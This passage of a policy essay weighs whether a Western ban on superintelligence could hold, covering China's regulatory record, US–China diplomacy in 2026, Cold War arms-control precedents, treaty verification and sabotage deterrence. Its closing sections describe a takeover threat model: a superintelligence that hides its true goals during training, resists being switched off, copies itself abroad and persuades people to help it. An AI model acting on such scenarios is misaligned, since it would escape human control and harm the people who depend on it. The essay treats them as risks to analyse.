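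Some Bitcoin miners stayed in China and hid their operations. The Cambridge estimate of China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July 2021 but was back at about 21% by January 2022. Some miners had probably never stopped, and had disguised their location or taken power from small hydroelectric stations. Later estimates still rank China among the leading mining countries.

Local protection also played a part. Xiao Yi, a city's Party secretary in Jiangxi province, had helped a mining company obtain subsidies and electricity. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. The sentence shows that Beijing took such defiance seriously, but also that a senior local official had sheltered a forbidden industry for years.

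A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than a ban on Bitcoin mining in one respect. A Bitcoin mine can be split among 50 barns because its machines hardly need to communicate. The chips in a frontier training run exchange data constantly and work best in the same place, so they would be much harder to hide in small groups. But Chinese AI companies already rent chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, and a ban that covered only data centres in China would push more of the work abroad, as happened with Bitcoin mining.

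China also had little to lose by banning cryptocurrency mining, which used a lot of coal power, helped people move money out of the country and contributed little to the country's technological ambitions. The Party would give up far more by stopping frontier AI research, so the speed of the mining ban shows that the state can shut down an industry quickly, but not that it would choose to do so with AI.

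#### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. He had recruited couples and forged an ethics approval. The public learned of the project only after the twins had been born and a second woman was pregnant.

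In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It had to convict him of practising medicine without a licence because no law specifically made his experiment a crime. A new article of the criminal code, in force since March 2021, punishes implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos with up to seven years in prison.

China's rules on superintelligence now resemble its rules on gene editing in 2018. Official documents warn of the danger, but no law makes creating superintelligence a crime. Imprisoning the developers afterwards would be of little use if the AI were already out of control. An AI project would be much easier to notice than He Jiankui's experiment, which needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one training a legal model.

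#### Limits on travel

Chinese authorities also have unusual power over AI researchers. They have reportedly advised researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These measures are meant to keep knowledge and talent in China, so they aren't evidence of caution about AI. But if Beijing ever banned superintelligence research, it could use the same powers to stop researchers from continuing it abroad. A democracy would find it much harder to stop its scientists from leaving.

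### Russia and the Gulf states

Other authoritarian governments impose even fewer limits on AI research. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russia's national AI strategy, which he approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, aims for technological independence and wider use of AI. A 2020 law lets companies test new technology under special regimes that exempt them from some rules. Russia's main AI ethics code, signed in 2021, is voluntary. The government tightly controls what people may say online, but Russia has no general law against building dangerous AI.

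The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In 2024 it published a non-binding charter of AI principles, including safety and human oversight. The government is also one of the country's main AI developers. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi builds the Falcon models, and the state-linked company G42 is developing some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China.

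In Saudi Arabia, the same government authority promotes AI and writes the ethical principles for it. The principles classify AI systems by risk and rule out those with unacceptable risks, but they are only guidelines. In 2025 the kingdom founded the AI company Humain under its sovereign wealth fund, which the crown prince chairs. A draft law from the same year would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in Saudi Arabia under foreign law, which would make the country more attractive to developers who want to avoid restrictions at home.

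None of the three has a frontier developer, and all of them depend on foreign chips. The Gulf projects need American export licences, so Washington can probably limit their progress more effectively than the Gulf states' own laws do. Under an American ban, the three states would matter mostly as places where American or Chinese companies might continue their work.

### Control and strategic exemptions

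Authoritarian governments restrain AI when it threatens their hold on society. China made chatbots pass political tests before the public could use them, even though this delayed its own companies. But China exempts what it considers strategic. Its 2023 measures on generative AI don't cover research, its Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting it, and TC260, its cybersecurity standards committee, puts innovation first.

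For now these two policies rarely conflict, because the CAC can censor a chatbot without stopping its developer's research. Superintelligence would bring them into conflict, because it could both give China a strategic advantage and threaten the Party's control. Which policy China's leaders chose would depend on whether they believed their developers could control superintelligence.

Reuters finds that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Officials who think this way will tend to respond to a warning with more testing rather than a halt. Xi's July speech fits this pattern. He asked for laws and monitoring, and wanted to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which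 wants an international halt, includes the speech. The passage suggests that Xi is aware of the danger, which is encouraging, but a government that planned to keep building AI would also want laws and monitoring.

Chinese officials also reject American proposals to slow down, though this doesn't necessarily mean they dismiss the danger. On the day TC260 released version 3.0, the state-owned China Daily accused American AI executives of a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

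Premise 3 is therefore true of China's rules as they stand in late 2026. They would delay the launch of a superintelligent chatbot, but they probably wouldn't stop a company from building it. The premise is much less reliable as a prediction, because the Party could extend the rules to cover development within weeks if it wanted to. *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival makes such a change somewhat more likely than it seemed a year ago.

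The mandatory standard for AI agents will be an early indication of whether China will regulate AI research. The research exemption will remain intact if the standard covers only products on sale, but if it also covers the agents that companies use to develop their next models, Chinese regulators will have their first binding rule against loss of control inside the laboratory.

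## Whether China would stop too

Premise 4 is that a Western ban would not lead China to stop. A ban could influence China by example, if Chinese leaders took it as evidence that the danger was real, or as part of a bargain in which each side stops on condition that the other does. The West could also put pressure on China by withholding chips or trade, or by threatening to wreck any Chinese project that came close to superintelligence.

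A unilateral ban by itself would only set an example. It might even weaken the West's position in later negotiations, because China would already have the Western halt that it would otherwise have to make concessions to get. A ban that Congress could lift if China kept working toward superintelligence would preserve some of that bargaining power.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent for cooperation on other shared risks. The agreement was easy to make because neither side wanted a machine to make that decision. A year later Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for AI and might be based in Shanghai. The United States had rejected attempts to regulate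 AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was due to lead US talks with China on AI, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, replied that it would be foolish not to test whether Beijing was open to one.

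Amodei published his call for pacing four days after Bessent spoke. China answered on 14 September, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest. The state-owned China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warned against using AI governance to lock in a technological advantage.

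These replies reveal little about how China would respond to a ban. Amodei had proposed that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allowed, while tightening controls on China. Even a Chinese official terrified of superintelligence would have had good reasons to reject that offer. The same China Daily editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks, but it didn't suggest that China would slow down if the United States did.

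Xi visited Washington later that month. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than almost every measurement of it, and added that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". That position is a serious obstacle to a mutual ban, which would require each side to open its data centres to the other's inspectors.

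The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses the term for all AI, so when he talks about guardrails on super intelligence, he doesn't necessarily mean the systems a ban would cover.

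The leaders met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump had just told an audience of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

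On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". This was a real change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start. He may not think the announcement contradicts his speech in Shenzhen, since a deal between two presidents isn't what he means by "globalist". Their next chance to fill in the details was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

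By the end of November the two countries' records looked like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Trump and Bessent reject it | The Foreign Ministry condemned the American proposal |
| International rules | Opposes regulation by international bodies | Wants a world AI organisation |
| Binding national limits on how capable a model may be | None | None |
| Known pauses in frontier work | Voluntary ones at OpenAI and Anthropic | None |

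China sounds more willing than the United States to accept international rules, but the only known pauses have been voluntary ones by American companies. Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt, so Bessent's claim that China wouldn't pause is a guess, as is the hope of Sanders and others that it would.

### Chinese scientists who want limits

The best reason to think China might follow a Western example is that some of its most eminent scientists already want limits. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. So did Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua dean who says China is only two or three months behind. Zhang evidently sees no conflict between pride in Chinese progress and wanting to stop short of superintelligence.

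Both men have also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including one that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that each could verify. The red line on self-improvement is weaker than a ban on superintelligence, because a company could approve every step and still build one.

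Some of these scientists have access to the leadership. Xue Lan, another participant, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in 2024. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework now warns, much as the scientists do, of AI that copies itself and seeks power, although its drafters could have got the idea elsewhere.

But the scientists are mostly professors, who don't run the leading companies or allocate the country's chips. They can't campaign against government policy as Hinton and Bengio can, so they have to persuade officials in private. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, and the leadership has not adopted their call for a prohibition. The scientists could matter a great deal if a Western ban made Chinese leaders wonder whether the danger was real, because the leaders would probably ask people like Yao.

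### Two precedents from the Cold War

#### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks, and his decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban that opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Part of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

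In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

A country that gives up a weapon can't count on its rival to do the same, even when the rival has signed a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, so Moscow ran little risk of getting caught continuing its program, and it couldn't check on the Americans either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program too. A country's restraint can't serve as an example to a rival that can't see it or doesn't believe in it. An American ban would have the same problem if Beijing suspected that the Pentagon was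 still building superintelligence in secret.

The case is much weaker evidence that the West would suffer from abstaining. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from its biological weapons. A country without superintelligence might have no comparable way to deter a country that had it.

#### Nuclear tests

The pause in nuclear testing is a more encouraging precedent, although it too began badly. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958 but resumed testing in September because the United States and Britain had not stopped. By then President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did too. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries exploded a nuclear device for almost three years, even though they had no treaty or inspectors.

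On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Preparing so many tests takes a long time, so Soviet engineers had almost certainly begun while the moratorium was in force. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks.

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance, as Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express. China refused to sign and tested its first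 bomb in October 1964.

Rivals who distrust each other can therefore both hold back for years and then agree a treaty. But restraint worked only when it was mutual. The Americans kept testing after the Soviets stopped in March 1958, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy attached conditions when they halted American tests. The parties also gave up very little, since they kept their arsenals and went on designing new weapons. And they could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. Under a ban on superintelligence, each side would have to give up the technology itself and trust that nobody was working on it in secret.

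On this evidence, premise 4 is probably right if the West relies only on the example of its own ban to persuade China. It is much less certain if the West offers its restraint as part of a bargain with China.

### Amodei's four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing. As The Indian Express and Sinha summarise them, from the easiest to the hardest, the two countries could:

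1. ban the use of AI to make biological weapons;
2. require tests of powerful models before release, for cyber and biological dangers and for whether the models do what their developers intend;
3. set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
4. pause frontier development completely.

Neither government benefits if terrorists can design a virus, so a ban on AI-made bioweapons should be achievable, but it would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence. Testing before release would leave companies free to use dangerous models internally. The speed limit would be the first of these measures to slow the process that worries Amodei most, and only the full pause resembles the bans that Sanders and others want. Amodei considers a full pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, mainly because each side would struggle to verify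 that the other had stopped.

Easy agreements could help the two sides build the trust and institutions they need for harder ones. The Korea Times suggests a similar path, from voluntary pledges between companies to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Amodei has since praised the incident channel in his November essay. But this approach takes time. Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped the number of nuclear missiles, and the first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. If a dangerous swarm of AI agents is only 6–12 months away, as he fears, negotiators could still be discussing the speed limit long after it was needed.

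Sinha objects to the SALT comparison because satellites can count missiles, but "a rate of self-improvement cannot be counted from anywhere". A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on the inputs to AI research.

### What inspectors could check

To verify a mutual ban, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, where the chips are and what they are doing. Large clusters are easy to find. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. It also needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. But a cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

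New chips would be relatively easy to track, because very few factories can make advanced processors or the memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the production line.

Existing chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a range of more than a million H100-equivalents. If China declared its chips at the start of a treaty, a declaration that hid a million H100-equivalents could look as plausible as an honest one. Inspectors might narrow the range by checking sales records and electricity use, but the treaty would have to work despite considerable doubt about how many chips China has.

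Finding out what a chip is doing requires access to the data centre. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could check that the recorded training would produce those snapshots. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run needs constant communication between the groups and running a chatbot doesn't.

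Reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of developers' compute. It makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a computer generates an attempt at a practice problem in the same way as an answer to a customer.

Recursive self-improvement leaves even fewer outward signs, but people inside a company could check some of the rules on it. For example, an evaluator could use the company's logs to check whether it had observed Amodei's proposed waiting period between finishing a model and letting researchers use it. This would catch a careless company, but not necessarily a government running a secret laboratory elsewhere. Whistleblowers and spies would be the main safeguard against such a laboratory, as they were against Biopreparat, whose scale the West learned about largely from defectors.

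Any limit on compute would also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 27,000 chips today will take 1,000 in three years. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly or stop researchers from discovering better methods.

Inspections would also expose secrets. American companies that accuse Chinese ones of copying their models would have to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. Beijing would worry just as much about American spies. Shavit's method is meant to reduce this problem by letting inspectors confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model, but nobody has used it to verify an agreement between rival states.

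### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based their draft treaty on what inspectors can count. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders think it took to train GPT-4 in 2022. Owners would have to submit any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to monitoring. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train a better frontier model.

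The limit is as low as 16 chips because larger clusters could finish a training run before inspectors found them. An H100 performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, by which time inspectors might well have found them, while 10,000 hidden chips would take three days. Enforcing such a low limit means tracking very small clusters, including many that belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

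Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would deal with the problem of better methods, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. China could do that more easily than a democracy could. An American court, for example, might well strike down a law against publishing certain mathematics.

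Under the institute's proposal, members would start by withholding chips from countries that refused to join and penalising them in other ways. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, defend this approach in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that governments would join once they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including themselves. They want members to state clearly in advance that they would use force, so that no country miscalculates, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

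Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on how certain governments are that superintelligence would end in disaster. They admit that a reckless state might take the risk if it thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Most governments that worry about superintelligence at all probably believe the odds are closer to those than to certain death. North Korea, their example of how even rogue states avoid suicide, also built nuclear weapons despite decades of sanctions and threats.

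Force is also plausible only against some countries. The draft treaty is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Together they could cut off almost any other country's chips and would seldom need to bomb anything. But if China refused to join, members would have to threaten a country that has hundreds of nuclear warheads, whereas Iran had none. The treaty is therefore much better at stopping third countries from cheating than at bringing China in.

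### Pressure

If China refused a treaty, the West could try to pressure it to stop. Export controls, the West's strongest tool, would be useful during a ban even if Beijing didn't change its mind, because they would still slow China's AI development.

The controls are less likely to persuade Beijing to stop. To bargain with them, the West would have to offer to relax them in return for a ban, and the extra chips would help China cheat. Trump seems unlikely to offer much anyway. After the Shenzhen meeting he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he could accept selling none. China has also shown that it will put up with a shortage to protect its own industry. It can retaliate too, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal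 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Amodei hopes that a wider American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. He may be right under pacing, but a ban would steadily reduce the lead, so the West would need to reach an agreement early. Sinha doubts the whole approach. He cites a game-theoretic model in which the country that is behind stops when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips, and he complains that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The United States would give up little by sharing such data, since American companies already publish a good deal about their own incidents.

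Other countries could add to the pressure. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global rules on AI was an "enormous risk". Xi presents China as a champion of international cooperation on AI, especially to developing countries. While Washington refuses to slow down, he can do this without restricting Chinese AI companies. If the West stopped and asked China to join it, he would have to restrict them or contradict his rhetoric. The embarrassment might make him more willing to talk, but it probably wouldn't decide whether China stopped. In 2016, for example, China ignored an international tribunal's ruling that rejected most of its claims in the South China Sea.

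Pressure on China can also weaken the example that a Western ban would set. The Chinese replies of 14 September focused on Amodei's wish to hold China back and largely ignored the accidents that had alarmed him. If a Western government banned superintelligence and tightened export controls on the same day, the Chinese response would probably be similar.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would know this and so would not try.

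A rival would start by spying to find out how far the project had got. It could then secretly corrupt the training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states are already in this position, because data centres are vulnerable and no great power would stand by while another acquired superintelligence. They want governments to make the position more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

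This proposal has an advantage over a treaty because China doesn't need to sign anything or admit inspectors. But deterrence requires each side to recognise when the other has crossed the line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while recursive self-improvement could look like an ordinary year of research until it was nearly complete. A government might therefore have to choose between waiting for proof, which could come too late, and attacking a project that might be no threat.

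Sabotage also may not work for long. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, repair a damaged data centre and spread its chips over more sites. A state that expected an attack might hide its project or hurry to finish before its rivals were ready. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China could retaliate against American data centres or against American forces in Asia. The threat of sabotage might also fail as a deterrent, because either side might doubt that the other would risk a war between nuclear powers over a computer program.

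A Western ban would change this balance. China could no longer claim that it needed superintelligence to keep up with the United States, and Western governments could truthfully say that they had accepted the same limits they demanded of China. China would also have no Western frontier projects to sabotage in return. However, a cyberattack on a well-defended laboratory may increasingly require AI as good as the defender's. The West's threat of sabotage would be most credible in the first years of a ban, while its models were still at least as capable as Chinese ones. After that, the West might have to rely more on bombs, which it would be much more reluctant to use.

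## What the first country to superintelligence would gain

Premise 5 is that the first country to reach superintelligence both gains a lasting advantage and keeps control of the system. If the advantage faded within a few years, the West could recover from coming second. If the winner lost control, it would matter much less which country had won.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to give one country lasting dominance over its rivals. Most technological leads fall far short of that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander points out that the pioneers of electricity and the car got rich without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has both. Even in weapons, most leads are a matter of degree. American stealth bombers were only slightly better than rivals' planes, whereas no rival had anything comparable to the atomic bomb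 when the United States built it. The objection to a ban assumes that superintelligence would be more like the bomb.

### How a lead of months could become dominance

The argument is that a country's AI progress speeds up once its AI can do AI research, so a rival that is months behind falls years behind in capability. The leader then uses its better AI to design weapons and expand its economy, and the rival is too weak to resist by the time it builds its own superintelligence.

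Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the strongest case that the first country to superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

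Anthropic makes the milder claim that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, because their advantage in chips will compound as AI does a growing share of the research. It expects governments to put new hacking or drone-coordination abilities into use within weeks. But it doesn't think either side will win for good, and it accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting them faster. This supports the view that the lead would be large and valuable, but not the stronger claim in premise 5.

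### Whether months would be enough

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think developers will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade if they keep scaling up AI. At ten times the old pace, an eight-month lead would be worth almost seven years of ordinary progress, far less than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example. Matching his example would take a lead of two or three years at that pace, or an eight-month lead with progress at 30 to 45 times the old pace.

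Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that AI will accelerate like this. They note that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and that each further gain in AI performance has required multiplying the compute. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so a rival would catch up soon after its own AI began to improve itself. But these trends come from research done mostly by people, so they are weak evidence about research done by millions of AIs. Even if the rival did catch up eventually, the leader might have a year or more of great superiority first.

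### Leaks and theft

Leads in software rarely last long. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They also expect a real race to involve espionage, because a model in a private company's networked data centre is easier to steal than nuclear secrets in a government facility. Aschenbrenner also thinks theft would be easy. He says somebody could explain the most important methods in an hour-long call, and that China might steal the automated AI researcher itself and start its own intelligence explosion.

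Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI is partly like this, since a thief with a sixteenth as many chips as the leader could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of a stolen model.

If China reached superintelligence first under a Western ban, its shortage of chips would put it at a disadvantage. Western governments could try to steal its model, or download it if the developer released it openly, and run it on far more chips than China could. They would have to lift their ban first, and act before China used its lead to stop them and before its chip production caught up in the 2030s.

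### From designs to weapons

The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until somebody manufactures the drones. Factories and armies have to make thousands of small decisions, and the people involved want different things and hide information from each other. More intelligence doesn't remove these obstacles. Bauschard adds that a country also needs minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines, and that the country with the best model may not have the most robots.

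Aschenbrenner replies that robots will eventually do the factory work and build more robot factories, so the leader will outproduce everyone else. But existing factories have to build the first robots, and he admits that China is better than the United States at building things.

China's strength in manufacturing makes an American victory less valuable and a Chinese one more dangerous. If the United States got superintelligence first, China could still produce somewhat worse weapons in enormous numbers. If China got it first, it would have both the best designs and the factories to make them. So critics of the race who stress manufacturing also give the West a reason to fear coming second. This argument doesn't apply to hacking, because a new cyberweapon doesn't need a factory.

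### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. An attacker could overcome such a deterrent only by destroying nearly all the weapons in a surprise attack or intercepting nearly all of them afterwards.

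A surprise attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, it would destroy all 12 only 54% of the time. Even at 99% each, at least one would survive in about one attempt in nine, and one submarine can destroy several cities.

Missile defence has a similar problem, because a country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. It could also protect its command systems from hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks.

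Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat all this. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the missiles on land, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. If one new kind of sensor revealed every submarine, the chances of destroying each one would not be independent, and the calculation above would greatly understate the danger. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon himself has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers such an ability fanciful.

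Fearon's argument is convincing for a lead of a few months, because building the sensors, drones and interceptors would take longer than that. It is much less convincing if the leader stays ahead for years and its rival doesn't adapt.

The United States, Britain and France could use their nuclear weapons to deter an invasion of their own territory, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have none. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, but he guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers have to expose themselves to advance. A Chinese lead would be most dangerous in places that China badly wants and the United States might not risk a nuclear war to defend.

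### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race what the winner would do in the year or two before its rival caught up. It could attack the rival's AI projects with hackers or bombs, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth while it lasted. The winner would lose its monopoly unless it stopped the rival from catching up.

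The United States faced this choice after 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs in the world. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow before then. Gwern thinks this might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

Stopping a rival's AI development by force would be difficult with today's weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country with superintelligent hackers might be able to disable those sites instead, but its rival might attack before it gets them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, explains that war is more likely when a country can't make a believable promise about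 its future behaviour. A government about to get superintelligence can promise not to abuse it, but nothing would force it to keep its word, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

A third answer, from Aschenbrenner, is that once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules against the spread of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China wouldn't attack first and that the United States could intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost.

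If China builds superintelligence first while the West abstains, the West can still end its ban and try to catch up unless China acts to stop it. To make its lead last, China would have to sabotage or coerce countries with nuclear weapons. It might well try, but the West's loss would then depend on China's willingness to take that risk as well as on its technology.

### Whether the winner would keep control

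Developers train a model by rewarding it for what it does, but they can't reliably tell why it does it. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is only to score highly may behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. A superintelligent system could pursue any goal better if it had more computers and money and nobody could switch it off. Rendall and colleagues stress that it could harm people without hating them, just by taking resources they needed.

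Such a system would not stay in the country that built it. It could copy itself to computers abroad, break into foreign systems or persuade people elsewhere to help it. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that China and the United States are each better off if the other keeps control of its AI.

A Western ban would remove the risk of a disaster caused by a Western superintelligence, but not by a Chinese one. Suppose the United States and China would each have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they built, independently of each other. If both built one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%, compared with 10% if only China did. If China's chance of losing control were 20%, the figures would be 28% and 20%. The ban reduces the danger in both cases, but it could increase the danger if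 an American superintelligence would have stopped China from building a dangerous one. That possibility is the best safety argument for building superintelligence first.

Alexander sees a contradiction in many arguments for racing. A lead of months is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, perhaps overnight, but then its developers have no time to test each version before the next one replaces it. If AI improves slowly enough for them to test it, a rival can usually catch up. He may overstate the contradiction, because progress at ten times the old pace would give the leader a large advantage and still leave some time for testing. But faster improvement still makes the system harder to control as it makes the lead more valuable.

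### The Hugging Face incident

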